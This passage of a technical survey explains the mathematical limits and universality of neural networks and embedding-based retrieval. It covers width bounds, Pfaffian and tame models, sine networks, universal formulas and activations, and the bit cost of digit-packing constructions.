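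The restriction on the cubic network is an inequality, so it removes part of the volume without lowering the dimension. Other activations can have the same effect. *Algebraic Geometry of Rational Neural Networks* (Grosdos, Robeva and Zubkov, 2025) studies the activation 1/z. With two inputs and two hidden neurons, the output is a fraction whose denominator is a product of two real linear expressions. The network can't produce a fraction whose denominator in lowest terms is x² + y², because x² + y² has no real linear factors.

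### Layers no wider than the input

The universal approximation theorem allows networks of unlimited size, but unlimited depth is not enough if every layer is narrow. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) proves this for monotonic activation functions, such as the ReLU and the logistic function.

A network has to tell which of two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space a point lies on. Every layer has width 3, and the final classifier is linear, so the last hidden layer must place the rings on opposite sides of a plane. An invertible linear layer stretches and turns the space, which leaves the rings linked. A non-invertible linear layer flattens the space, which always makes linked rings cross, so later layers receive the same values for a point on one ring and a point on the other. A monotonic activation keeps points in the same order along each coordinate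 or reverses the whole order, so the rings can't pass through each other unless they end up touching. The rings are therefore still linked or touching at the last layer, and no plane can separate them.

The argument extends to linked surfaces in higher dimensions, so universal approximation with monotonic activations needs a width of at least n + 1, where n is the input dimension. Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke proved in 2017 that n + 1 is the exact minimum for ReLU networks with a single output. For several outputs, *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2020) showed that the minimum is the larger of n + 1 and the number of outputs when error is averaged over the inputs. ReLU networks sometimes need more width if the error has to be small at every input.

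This limit does not apply to most large networks, because they can fold space. Many have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A skip connection lets a ReLU network compute x + 2·ReLU(−x), which equals |x| and folds the negative half of the line onto the positive half. Ren and Lim show that linked sets can also be separated by attention (which language models use to combine information from different positions in a text) and by activations that fall and then rise, such as GELU. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, architectures that could not fold had more trouble with pairs of classes that were more strongly linked.

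### Narrow output layers

The last layer of a language model limits what the model can fit, even if the earlier layers use skip connections and attention. The earlier layers turn a text into a list of h numbers, and the last layer gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score that is a weighted sum of those numbers. A matrix of the scores for many texts, with one row per text and one column per token, therefore has rank at most h. For 100,000 texts, 100,000 tokens and h = 4,096, the matrix has ten billion entries, but by the formula for low-rank matrices the possible scores form a set of only about 0.8 billion dimensions. Adding parameters to the earlier layers can't enlarge this set. Turning the scores into logarithms of probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which raises the rank by at most one.

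Picking the right token is much easier than matching all the probabilities. Even with h = 2, any token can have the highest score if we space the tokens' weight vectors evenly around a circle of radius 1 and point the text's vector at the token we want. But with 100,000 tokens, the highest score exceeds the next one by only about two billionths.

A similar trade-off between dimension and margin has caused a dispute about search systems. Many search systems turn each document and query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the documents whose embeddings have the largest inner products with the query's. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines how many dimensions such a system needs if every set of k documents has to be the correct answer to some query. The paper requires all embeddings to have length 1 and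 every relevant document to score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one.

Under these conditions, the queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap. These balls all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that the number of sets is at most (1 + 1/γ)^p, where p is the embedding dimension. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, being able to retrieve any set of 10 documents requires at least 52 dimensions. Sets of 100 require at least 425, and sets of 1,000 require at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

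Weller and colleagues also optimised the embeddings directly by gradient descent, without a language model, and added documents until training could no longer make every pair retrievable. They extrapolated from small cases to estimate that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for about four million documents and 4,096 for about 250 million.

They then built a dataset called LIMIT from 50,000 short texts about what people like, with queries such as "who likes apples?" that each have two correct answers. The embedding models they tested struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their first 100 results. However, this is weak evidence for a limit set by dimension. Directly optimised embeddings solved a 46-document version with 12 dimensions. The embedding models had at least 1,024 dimensions, but the best of them found less than 60% of that version's correct answers in its first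 two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents together with the queries, answered every query correctly.

In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) reply that the dimension needed grows very slowly with the number of documents. If any positive margin is acceptable, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, by a 1985 result of Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl.

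For pairs of documents, that means five dimensions. Give each document its own number t and the embedding (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve the documents numbered a and b, use the polynomial

ε − (t − a)²(t − b)²,

where ε is a very small positive number, and take its five coefficients as the query. The inner product of the query with a document is the value of the polynomial at that document's t, which is positive for a and b and negative for all the others. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 doesn't change these signs.

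The margin is again the limitation, because Bangachev and colleagues guarantee only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ for pairs from a million documents in five dimensions, which is useless if the embeddings contain any noise or rounding. They also prove that the largest margin possible in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k). To get within a constant factor of that margin, a dimension proportional to k·log(M/k) is necessary and sufficient, where M is the number of documents. For a fixed k, squaring the number of documents only about doubles the required dimension.

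Their experiments suggest that the pessimistic extrapolation came mostly from the training objective. They got results similar to those of Weller and colleagues when they used the same objective, which compares each relevant document with all the others. When they used an objective that scores each pair of query and document separately, training succeeded in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The experiments optimised the embeddings directly, so they don't establish that a language model could learn such embeddings from text. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) applies the result of Alon and colleagues to databases of facts and leaves the same question open.

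The favourable results depend on each query having few relevant documents. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of retrieval problems of increasing size m for which the embedding dimension must grow exponentially with m, even if any positive margin is acceptable. Because 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough, some queries in these problems must have exponentially many relevant documents.

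## When missed targets cannot even be approximated

A model with too few parameters can fit almost no target exactly, but it might still come as close as we like to every target, just as fractions come as close as we like to every real number. Some very simple formulas do this with a single parameter. Most models that people train cannot, even if their parameters can take arbitrarily large values.

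### A curve that comes close to every point of a square

Yarotsky describes a model with one parameter w and two outputs, sin w and sin(√2·w). As w grows, the outputs trace a curve inside the square whose sides run from −1 to 1. Neither output changes more than √2 times as fast as w, so the model is Lipschitz and the curve has no area. Yet the curve comes arbitrarily close to every point of the square.

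To see why, we can treat w and √2·w as the angles of two clock hands. Each time w increases by 2π, the first hand makes one full turn and the second makes √2 turns. Because √2 is irrational, the second hand is in a new position every time the first completes a turn. Among any N + 1 of these positions, two must lie within 1/N of a turn of each other. If k turns of the first hand separate those two, every further k turns shift the second hand by the same small amount, and repeating this carries it around the whole dial. So for any two directions we choose, some value of w points the first hand exactly in one and the second within 1/N of a turn of the other, however large N is.

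The target (0, 1) is an example. The first output is 0 whenever w is a whole multiple of π. At w = 6π the second output is about 0.9989, and at w = 204π it is within a millionth of 1. The second output never equals 1 while the first is 0, because √2 would then have to be a ratio of whole numbers.

Leopold Kronecker proved the general theorem in 1884. Any number of clock hands turning at constant speeds will come arbitrarily close to every combination of directions, provided that no whole-number multiples of their speeds, not all zero, add up to zero. A single parameter w can therefore approximate any list of target values between −1 and 1, however long, using outputs such as sin(w), sin(√2·w), sin(√3·w) and sin(√5·w). However, gradient descent gets stuck far from almost all of these targets.

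### Bounded parameters

The curve gets closer to its targets only at larger and larger values of w. If each parameter is limited to a closed, bounded range, a continuous model's reachable set is compact. It therefore contains all its limit points, and every target outside it is a positive distance away. If the model is also Lipschitz and has fewer parameters than target dimensions, almost every target is outside the set.

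We can also limit how many targets lie within a given distance ε of the reachable set. Suppose that the W parameters each lie between 0 and 1 and that the model stretches ordinary straight-line distances by at most a factor L. Cut the parameter cube into cells so small that the outputs from each cell are at most ε apart, and pick one output from each. Any target within ε of the reachable set is then within 2ε of one of the picked outputs. The volume of all such targets is therefore at most

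(number of cells) × (volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 2ε).

Marchetti and colleagues state this bound using the smallest number of balls that cover the reachable set, and interpret the volume as a measure of how much a model can approximate. The number of cells grows like 1/ε^W and the volume of each ball shrinks like ε^d, so the bound shrinks like ε^(d−W).

With W = 2, d = 10, L = 1 and ε = 0.05, cutting each side of the parameter square into 29 pieces gives 841 cells, each with a diagonal of about 0.049. A ten-dimensional ball of radius 0.1 has a volume of about 2.55 × 10⁻¹⁰. The total volume of 841 such balls is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, so at most about 2 in 10 million of the targets in the unit cube lie within 0.05 of anything the model can produce. A tolerance of 0.3 needs only 25 cells and raises the bound to 0.39, so at least 61% of the cube is still more than 0.3 away from anything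 the model can produce.

The bound depends heavily on the stretch factor L. With ε = 0.05, it rises to about 0.2% of the cube at L = 100, and when L exceeds about 2,200 it is larger than the whole cube and excludes nothing.

The same calculation shows that w must cover an interval of length at least about 35 for Kronecker's curve to come within 0.01 of every point of the square in both coordinates. With ten outputs, whose frequencies are 1 and the square roots of the first nine primes, the interval must be at least about 400 trillion long.

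### Polynomial equations that survive limits

Many models cannot approximate most targets even when their parameters are unbounded. The simplest cases are models whose outputs are polynomials in the parameters. For example, a model with one parameter w and outputs y₁ = w² and y₂ = w³ always satisfies y₁³ − y₂² = 0. Because the left-hand side is continuous, it must also be zero at any target the outputs approach. It is −3 at (1, 2), so the model cannot approximate that target, however large w is.

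An equation of this kind exists for every polynomial model with W less than d. Suppose that one parameter w produces two outputs, each a polynomial of degree at most 3. A polynomial of degree 4 in y₁ and y₂ has 15 coefficients. Substituting the two outputs gives a polynomial in w of degree at most 12, which has 13 coefficients. Setting these 13 to zero gives 13 linear equations in the 15 original coefficients, so there is a nonzero solution. With more parameters and outputs, the same argument works if the degree is high enough, because the number of unknown coefficients grows like the d-th power of the degree, while the number of equations grows only like the W-th power.

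The targets that satisfy a nonzero polynomial equation form a closed set with no volume. A theorem of Wongkew, quoted in *Volume estimates of sublevel sets of real polynomials* (2017), shows that the targets within δ of this set, inside a ball of fixed radius, have volume at most a constant times δ when δ is small. The constant depends only on the radius, the dimension and the degree of the equation. *Covering Number of Real Algebraic Varieties and Beyond* (2023) improves on earlier bounds like this one and applies them directly to the outputs of polynomial models. These bounds depend on the number of variables and the degree of the polynomials, but not on a stretch factor.

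### Pfaffian functions

Most networks use activation functions that are not polynomials, such as the logistic function. Many of these are Pfaffian functions, a larger class that Askold Khovanskii introduced. A Pfaffian function is a polynomial in the variables and a list of smooth functions. The derivatives of each function in the list must be polynomials in the variables, that function and the functions before it.

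*Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (Lezeau and Lotz, 2026) gives several examples. The exponential function qualifies because it is its own derivative. The logistic function y has derivative y(1 − y), and tanh has derivative 1 − y². The function arctan needs a list of two functions. The first is 1/(1 + x²), whose derivative is −2x times its own square. The second is arctan itself, whose derivative is the first function.

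The sine function does not fit this pattern on the whole number line. Its derivative is the cosine, whose derivative is minus the sine, so neither can come first in the list. The sine does fit the pattern on bounded intervals. Between −π and π, for example, we can start the list with t = tan(x/2), whose derivative is (1 + t²)/2, and continue with c = cos²(x/2), whose derivative is −tc. Then sin x = 2tc. Longer intervals need more complicated formulas because t becomes infinite at π.

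Khovanskii proved that the solution set of a system of Pfaffian equations has a limited number of separate pieces, and that the limit depends only on the complexity of the formulas, not on the constants in them. The equation sin x = 0 has infinitely many separate solutions, so no Pfaffian construction can produce the sine on the whole line. The limit can be huge. For a network with h sigmoid neurons, the general bound that Lezeau and Lotz use contains the factor 2^(h(h−1)/2), which is 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ for a hundred neurons. But what follows only requires the limit to be finite.

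Yarotsky used Khovanskii's result to prove that, for a Pfaffian model with W less than d, the reachable set together with all its limit points has measure zero. The proof is easiest to picture for a curve in a unit square, where W = 1 and d = 2. N + 1 lines in each direction divide the square into N² small squares, with the lines placed so that the curve never runs along one. Unless the whole curve lies inside one small square, it crosses a line bordering each small square it enters. The first output equals a constant where the curve crosses a vertical line, and the second output does where it crosses a horizontal line. By Khovanskii's theorem, the curve crosses each line at most M times, where M is the same for every line and every N.

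The curve therefore crosses the lines at most 2(N + 1)M times, and each crossing touches at most four small squares. If M = 10 and N is a million, the curve visits at most about 80 million of the trillion small squares, or 0.008% of the area. The limit points lie in the visited squares or on the lines, so the area that can contain them shrinks to zero as N grows. In higher dimensions, a model with too few parameters visits at most a constant times N^(d−1) of the N^d small cubes. This argument doesn't apply to Kronecker's curve, because that curve crosses every line inside its square infinitely often.

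So every ball of targets contains a smaller ball that a Pfaffian model with too few parameters can't approach, however large its parameters. For almost every target, the error has a positive lower bound that holds for all parameter settings, but the theorem doesn't give its size. The result covers every formula that combines arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms, sines and arcsines, as long as each step is well defined and the input to every sine stays within a bounded interval.

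Pfaffian functions are smooth, so the class excludes the ReLU, which has a kink. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader theory that includes both. Roughly, a set is tame if it belongs to a collection that is closed under the usual logical and geometric operations, and in which every subset of the number line consists of finitely many points and intervals. A tame set keeps the same dimension when its limit points are added. The reachable set of a tame model with W parameters has dimension at most W, so its limit points can't fill any volume when W is less than d. If a set isn't tame, adding its limit points can raise its dimension. The paper gives the example of a curve that winds towards a sphere at two frequencies whose ratio is irrational, and whose limit points fill the sphere's whole surface.

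Almost all standard networks are tame. Bareilles and colleagues surveyed 400 activation functions and estimate that about 6% are not tame, apparently those that use sines or cosines on an unlimited range. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the components of transformers, the networks behind large language models, are tame. Transformers often use sines to mark the position of each token in a text. If the frequencies and the maximum length are fixed, these sines take only finitely many values and cause no difficulty. If the frequencies are trainable and have no upper limit, the network could oscillate without bound, and the theory would no longer apply to it.

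### Three degrees of flexibility

For formulas that do contain unbounded sines, *Structure of universal formulas* (Yarotsky, 2023) distinguishes three increasingly demanding properties. They apply to a family of functions that one formula with a fixed number of parameters produces on the interval from 0 to 1.

- **Infinite VC dimension.** A family shatters a set of points if it can produce every pattern of positive and non-positive values on them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters, and it is infinite if there are such sets of every size.
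- **Approximation on every finite set.** For any finite list of points, any values at those points and any tolerance, some function in the family comes within the tolerance at every point.
- **Approximation on the whole interval.** For any continuous function and any tolerance, some function in the family comes within the tolerance everywhere from 0 to 1.

Each property implies the ones listed before it. A fixed formula built from elementary functions lacks even the first property if the inputs to its sines stay bounded, because Khovanskii's theorem limits how often its outputs can change sign. Kratsios and colleagues prove that fixed-size tame networks also have finite VC dimension, even with unbounded weights.

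The two-parameter family c·sin(ωx) has infinite VC dimension. The parameter ω corresponds to w in Kronecker's theorem, and the input points correspond to the speeds. For instance, at the points 1/√2, 1/√3, 1/√5 and so on for the first hundred primes, we can choose c and ω so that the function comes arbitrarily close to any hundred values.

But the family fails on some much smaller sets. Suppose that y₁ to y₅ are its values at five equally spaced points with spacing v. The addition formula for sines gives

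y₁ + y₃ = 2cos(ωv)·y₂ and y₃ + y₅ = 2cos(ωv)·y₄.

Suppose the values have the signs + + + − +. In the first equation, the left-hand side and y₂ are both positive, so cos(ωv) must be positive. In the second, the left-hand side is positive and y₄ is negative, so cos(ωv) must be negative. No choice of c and ω can produce these signs.

This also rules out close approximations. Any function less than 1 away from the target (1, 1, 1, −1, 1) at all five points would have the same signs as the target, which c·sin(ωx) cannot have. The largest error is therefore always at least 1, and the function that is zero everywhere has a largest error of exactly 1. Adding a phase, to make c·sin(ωx + h), doesn't help, because the two equations still hold.

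### Sums of sine waves

A network with one hidden layer of N sine neurons computes a sum of N waves,

g(x) = c₁sin(ω₁x + h₁) + … + c_N sin(ω_N x + h_N),

if we leave out the output bias. It has 3N parameters, and its frequencies can be as large as we like. Yarotsky proves that the values of every such sum satisfy a polynomial equation that does not depend on the parameters.

To derive it, take 4N + 1 equally spaced points, call the values there y₁, y₂ and so on, and arrange them in a square table with 2N + 1 rows. The first row holds y₁ to y₂ₙ₊₁ (with n = N), the second starts at y₂, the third at y₃, and so on. Moving along a row shifts the input by a multiple of the spacing. When we shift a sine wave by s, the addition formula gives

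sin(ω(x + s) + h) = sin(ωx + h)·cos(ωs) + cos(ωx + h)·sin(ωs).

Only cos(ωs) and sin(ωs) depend on the position in the row, so each wave contributes a combination of the same two lists of numbers to every row. With N waves, every row is a combination of the same 2N lists. The table has 2N + 1 rows, one too many for them to be independent, so its determinant is zero.

For a single wave the equation is

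y₁y₃y₅ + 2y₂y₃y₄ − y₃³ − y₁y₄² − y₂²y₅ = 0.

A target with a single spike in the middle, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), makes the left-hand side −1, so one wave can't approximate it. Likewise, for any N, N waves can't approximate a target of 4N + 1 values in which the middle value is 1 and the rest are 0. The table for this target has ones along one diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 1 or −1. The determinant stays nonzero if every value changes by less than 1/(2N + 1), because each entry on that diagonal is still larger than all the others in its row combined. The network must therefore miss the target by at least 1/(2N + 1) at one or more of the points. For a hundred waves and 401 points, that is about 0.005.

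Since sums of sine waves include the family c·sin(ωx), they have infinite VC dimension, but no fixed number of them can approximate arbitrary values on every finite set. Yarotsky also works out exactly which new functions they can approach on the whole interval. Two waves with nearly equal frequencies can almost cancel. As the gap δ between the frequencies shrinks,

[sin((ω + δ)x) − sin(ωx)]/δ

approaches x·cos(ωx), while the coefficients grow without limit. All the new functions arise from effects of this kind. They are sums of polynomials and of sine waves multiplied by powers of x, and N limits the number of terms. For example, a single wave can approach any straight line, and two waves can approach any cubic polynomial.

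### Networks with one layer of sines

A similar equation holds for many larger networks. Yarotsky allows any fixed number of neurons with two kinds of activation. Some are made of polynomial pieces, such as the ReLU, its leaky and squared versions, and the step function. Others are transcendental, meaning that no polynomial equation links input and output, such as the sine, tanh, the logistic function and the Gaussian e^(−x²). If every path from the input to the output passes through at most one transcendental neuron, the network's values at some fixed number of equally spaced points always satisfy a nonzero polynomial equation. The network therefore can't approximate arbitrary values on every finite set. This result covers, for example, a fixed-size network with one sine layer and any number of ReLU layers before and after it.

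The ReLU layers complicate the proof because the network switches between different formulas as x moves along the interval. Yarotsky handles this with van der Waerden's theorem, which guarantees that if we colour enough equally spaced points with a fixed number of colours, some equally spaced subset of any desired length has a single colour. Here each colour stands for one combination of the ReLU pieces in use, so one formula applies throughout a single-coloured subset, and its values there satisfy a polynomial equation. We don't know in advance which subset this will be, but multiplying the left-hand sides for all the possible subsets gives one polynomial that is always zero. The theorem can require an enormous number of points, so Yarotsky's result sets no useful limit on how well such a network fits a small data set.

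The restriction to one layer matters for sines but not for tanh and logistic networks, which are Pfaffian at any depth. In the four-parameter formula c·sin(ω·e^(bx) + h), the input passes through an exponential before it reaches the sine. For any finite set of distinct points, almost every b makes the numbers e^(bx) satisfy the condition in Kronecker's theorem, so suitable choices of ω and c bring the formula arbitrarily close to any values at those points. Yarotsky proves that the exponential can be replaced by any non-polynomial function with a convergent power series.

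This formula still can't approximate every function on the whole interval. Apart from the functions it computes exactly, it can approach only straight lines, exponentials plus a constant, and ordinary sine waves. It can match x² to any accuracy at a million chosen points, but somewhere between those points its error must exceed some fixed amount. Yarotsky considers families like this especially dangerous for learning, because a nearly perfect fit to the training data is always possible and almost never means the model has found the underlying function.

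Networks with two hidden layers of sines behave the same way if the second layer has a single neuron. Yarotsky conjectures that this is true of all fixed-size sine networks. Some formulas can approximate every continuous function on the interval, and *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) notes that several of them get their weights from a winding path like Kronecker's.

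## Fixed-size formulas that approximate every function, and what they cost in bits

A universal formula has a fixed number of parameters and can come as close as we like to every continuous function on an interval. Michael Boshernitzan published one in 1986. It has four parameters, a, b, c and d, and Yarotsky writes it as

y(x) = c + ∫₀^(x+a) [bd / (1 + d² − cos(bt))] · cos(eᵗ) dt.

When d is very small, the fraction is close to zero except for narrow spikes at the multiples of 2π/b, each with an area of about 4.4. As x increases, the integral therefore stays nearly constant between spikes and jumps at each one by about 4.4 times the value of cos(eᵗ) at that spike. A large b puts the jumps close together. Increasing a moves them to larger t, where the angle eᵗ makes many turns from one spike to the next. For almost every b, we can then choose a to bring the jump sizes close to any list of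 numbers between −4.4 and 4.4, much as Kronecker's curve comes close to every point of a square. The constant c sets the starting height. This gives a staircase with steps as fine as we like, which can follow any continuous curve.

In 2000 Miklós Laczkovich and Imre Ruzsa found universal formulas that don't need an integral.

### Universal activation functions

A neural network of fixed size can also be universal if its activation function is unusual enough, as Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus proved in 1999. Their proof uses the fact that a single infinite list of functions can contain arbitrarily close approximations to every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1. The polynomials with rational coefficients form such a list. A function u can be built so that its graph between 2k and 2k + 1 is a copy of the k-th polynomial's graph between 0 and 1. The formula u(x + w) has one parameter,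 w, and setting w = 2k gives the k-th polynomial for x between 0 and 1, so the formula can approximate every continuous function on that interval.

Maiorov and Pinkus's activation is smooth and rises steadily from 0 to 1, so its graph broadly resembles that of the logistic function. However, the proof only establishes that the activation exists and gives no simple expression for it, as Li, Yang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy*.

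Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, achieved the same with two familiar functions, the sine and its inverse, the arcsine. He calls a set of activations superexpressive if some network of fixed size that uses them can approximate every continuous function. His construction starts from the triangular wave

θ(x) = arcsin(sin πx)/π,

which rises and falls in straight lines between −½ and ½. Adding x to it gives a staircase whose flat steps alternate with ramps of the same width. On each flat step, x + θ(x) equals an odd whole number m, so the staircase converts a position on the interval into the number of a step.

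The network then computes θ(s·sin(wm)), multiplied by a constant. For a suitable w, the numbers sin(wm) for the different steps satisfy the condition in Kronecker's theorem, so for any values we choose for the steps, some s brings all the outputs close to them. The ramps would spoil the fit, so Yarotsky uses four shifted copies of the staircase and multiplies each by a window function that is zero on that copy's ramps. The four windows sum to 1 everywhere. Sine neurons can approximate the multiplication because (2 − 2cos(δx))/δ² is close to x² when δ is small, and xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

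The proof describes a search for s, but Yarotsky considers this search infeasible in practice even for a fairly small number of steps.

### From one variable to many

These constructions handle functions of one variable. A theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1957, building on work with his student Vladimir Arnold, extends them to any number of variables. It states that every continuous function f on the n-dimensional unit cube has the form

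f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ g(λ₁χᵢ(x₁) + … + λₙχᵢ(xₙ)), with i running from 1 to 2n + 1.

The numbers λ and the increasing functions χᵢ are the same for every f, and only the one-variable function g depends on f. So every continuous function of many variables can be built from one-variable functions and addition. The formula for xy above is a simple example, since it builds a product from squares and sums.

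We build a universal network with n inputs by replacing g and each χᵢ with a one-input universal network. With two inputs there are five functions χᵢ, each applied to both inputs, and five copies of g, which makes 15 small networks. With ten inputs there are 231. The replacement for g is continuous, so small errors in the χᵢ cause only small errors in the output. Maiorov and Pinkus use three neurons for each one-variable function, so their network has 105 hidden neurons for two inputs, and the number of neurons grows like n².

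The theorem doesn't reduce the amount of information needed to specify f, because g contains all of it. The theorem also makes the size of the parameters hard to estimate. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why earlier work on universal networks had no explicit bounds on parameter size. Li and colleagues built fixed-size networks without the theorem that approximate a smooth function together with its derivatives, and the width of these networks grows exponentially with n.

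### Writing a data set into one number

A formula that only has to match a finite list of values can be much simpler. For example, writing the digits of 0.31, 0.74 and 0.52 one after another stores all three values in one number, 0.317452. This number is close to the first value. Multiplying it by 100 and dropping the whole part gives 0.7452, which is close to the second, and doing so again gives 0.52, the third.

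Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, turned this trick into a smooth formula with one parameter α:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α), for x = 0, 1, 2, …

The integer τ is the number of binary digits stored for each value. Multiplying by 2^τ moves the binary digits τ places to the left. Because the sine repeats, whole turns don't change its value, so no separate step is needed to remove them. The values must lie between 0 and 1, and the error is below π/2^(τ−1), or about 0.025 with τ = 8. With suitable values of α, Boué produced drawings of animals (including an elephant), a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", and small colour photographs.

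The parameter has to be extremely precise. Storing a thousand values at 8 bits each takes 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits. One of Boué's photographs has 3,072 values and takes about 7,400 digits.

This formula is consistent with the limits on polynomial models. At each whole number x, it is the polynomial 4z(1 − z) applied xτ times, starting from z = α. For any fixed τ, the outputs therefore satisfy a polynomial equation, so the formula can't approximate every list arbitrarily well. Greater accuracy requires a larger τ, which raises the polynomial's degree at each x. With τ = 8, the degree is 256 at x = 1 and 65,536 at x = 2.

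### Cells and digits

*Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, by Zilan Cheng, Li-Lian Wang and Zhongjian Wang, extends digit packing from lists to continuous functions of n inputs. It avoids Kolmogorov's theorem and gives every parameter explicitly. The construction has four steps:

1. Divide each side of the input cube into k equal pieces. This cuts the cube into cells, which we number 0, 1, 2 and so on.
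2. Take the target's value at one corner of each cell and round it down to a multiple of a small step δ. After a shift that removes negative values, each cell has a whole number between 0 and b − 1, for some base b.
3. Use these whole numbers as the base-b digits of a single integer A.
4. For an input x, work out the number r of its cell, extract digit r of A, and convert it back into a value.

Suppose that the target is f(x) = 0.9 − 0.5x² for x from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and that we use three cells. (The full construction adds a cell for the endpoint x = 1.) The values at the left ends of the cells are 0.9, about 0.844 and about 0.678. Rounding down to tenths gives the digits 9, 8 and 6, which we pack as

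A = 9 + 8·10 + 6·100 = 689.

For the input x = 0.5, the whole part of 3x is 1, so x is in cell 1. Dividing A by 10 and by 100 and dropping the fractions gives 68 and 6, so digit 1 is 68 − 10·6 = 8. The output is therefore 0.8, while the target is 0.775. The error is largest near x = 1, where the output is 0.6 and the target is close to 0.4.

The error is at most the target's variation within one cell plus the rounding step. It stays within a tolerance ε if the cells are small enough that the target varies by at most ε/2 in each, and the rounding step is at most ε/2.

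A network can carry out these steps with a single activation function that equals 2^t − 1 for negative t and the whole part of t otherwise. The first n neurons, one per input, find the position of the cell. One more neuron uses the exponential to compute b^(−r), up to a fixed scaling and shift, and two others compute the whole parts of A/b^r and A/b^(r+1). The network therefore has n + 3 hidden neurons, whatever the target and the tolerance.

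Fan and colleagues instead pack the digits as remainders, using the Chinese remainder theorem. Given several divisors, no two of which share a common factor, the theorem guarantees that some whole number leaves whatever remainders we choose. For example, 1,230 leaves the remainders 9, 8 and 6 when divided by 11, 13 and 17, so it stores the same three digits as 689. The network has to calculate each divisor from the cell number, and their formula for this produces enormous divisors. As a result, where ordinary packing needs an integer with n digits, theirs needs one with roughly n² digits.

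### The smallest universal network

Cheng, Wang and Wang reduce the number of hidden neurons to n + 1 with an activation that works like Maiorov and Pinkus's catalogue. When the input t is negative, the activation rounds it down to a whole number. When t is positive, the activation's values list the digits of every one-digit number in base 2, then every two-digit number in base 3, then every three-digit number in base 4, and so on, including numbers with leading zeros. Each digit takes up one unit of length.

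Suppose three cells have the rounded values 2, 0 and 3. The three-digit numbers in base 4 begin at t = 20, and 203 comes after 35 others, so its digits begin at 20 + 3·35 = 125. The activation equals 2 at 125, 0 at 126 and 3 at 127. A single neuron that adds 125 to the cell number therefore returns the cell's rounded value, and the other n neurons find the cell.

The network has 3n + 3 weights and biases. If we fix the tolerance and limits on the target's size and steepness, only one weight or bias depends on the target, so W = 1 in the earlier notation.

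With two or more inputs, no smaller network is universal. Suppose the first hidden layer has fewer than n neurons, where n is the number of inputs. Then there is a line through the centre of the cube along which the weighted sum entering each of these neurons stays constant, so the network gives the same output at the centre and at a point on the cube's surface. If the target function is the largest difference from the centre in any coordinate, it equals 0 at the centre and ½ at the surface point, so the network's error is at least ¼ at one of them. This argument works for every activation function.

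The first layer must therefore have at least n neurons, but a single layer of any fixed width isn't enough. Cheng, Wang and Wang prove that such a layer misses the function e^(x₁² + … + xₙ²) by at least some fixed amount. A neuron's output in this layer doesn't change in directions perpendicular to its weights. If we choose one such direction for each neuron and differentiate the single-layer network's output along all of them in turn, every term vanishes. Differentiating the function in the same way gives a result that is nonzero somewhere in the cube, whichever directions we choose. The proof also covers activations that have no derivative, as long as the area under the activation's absolute value is finite on every bounded interval. A universal network therefore needs a second layer and at least n + 1 hidden neurons.

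Namig Guliyev and Vugar Ismailov showed in 2016 that a single neuron is enough for functions of one input. The number of neurons needed also depends on whether the activation can have jumps. With two inputs and a continuous activation, three neurons are enough to make the error small on average, but not at every point.

### The price in bits

A computer stores each parameter in a finite number of bits, which limits every formula in the same way. Suppose that a formula has W parameters of B bits each. It then has at most 2^(WB) different settings. Suppose also that it has to match any list of N values between −M and M, each to within ε. The possible lists fill an N-dimensional cube with sides of length 2M, and one setting serves only the lists in a cube with sides of length 2ε. To cover the large cube, the settings must satisfy

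2^(WB) · (2ε)^N ≥ (2M)^N.

Dividing by (2ε)^N and taking logarithms gives the inequality that Yarotsky states for universal formulas:

N · log₂(M/ε) ≤ W · B.

The product WB is the total number of bits in the parameters. For an accuracy of one part in a hundred, M/ε = 100 and each value takes about 6.64 bits, so one 64-bit parameter can fix at most 9 values. Boshernitzan's formula, with four such parameters, can fix at most 38. The inequality assumes that the N values can vary independently, so it doesn't apply directly to a smooth function measured at closely spaced points, where each value nearly determines the next.

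For smooth functions, we can count cells instead. Suppose the target satisfies the Hölder condition with exponent α, so that it varies by at most a constant times r^α over a distance r. To keep the variation within each cell below ε/2, the cells must have a width of order ε^(1/α), so their number is of order ε^(−n/α). Storing each rounded value separately takes about log₂(1/ε) bits per cell, so plain digit packing takes on the order of ε^(−n/α)·log(1/ε) bits in total.

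Cheng, Wang and Wang remove the logarithm by storing the differences between the rounded values of neighbouring cells. Each difference is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 steps, so it fits into one base-5 digit, or about 2.3 bits. A second activation of the catalogue type adds up the differences along a path from the first cell to the cell that contains the input. The total number of bits is of order ε^(−n/α).

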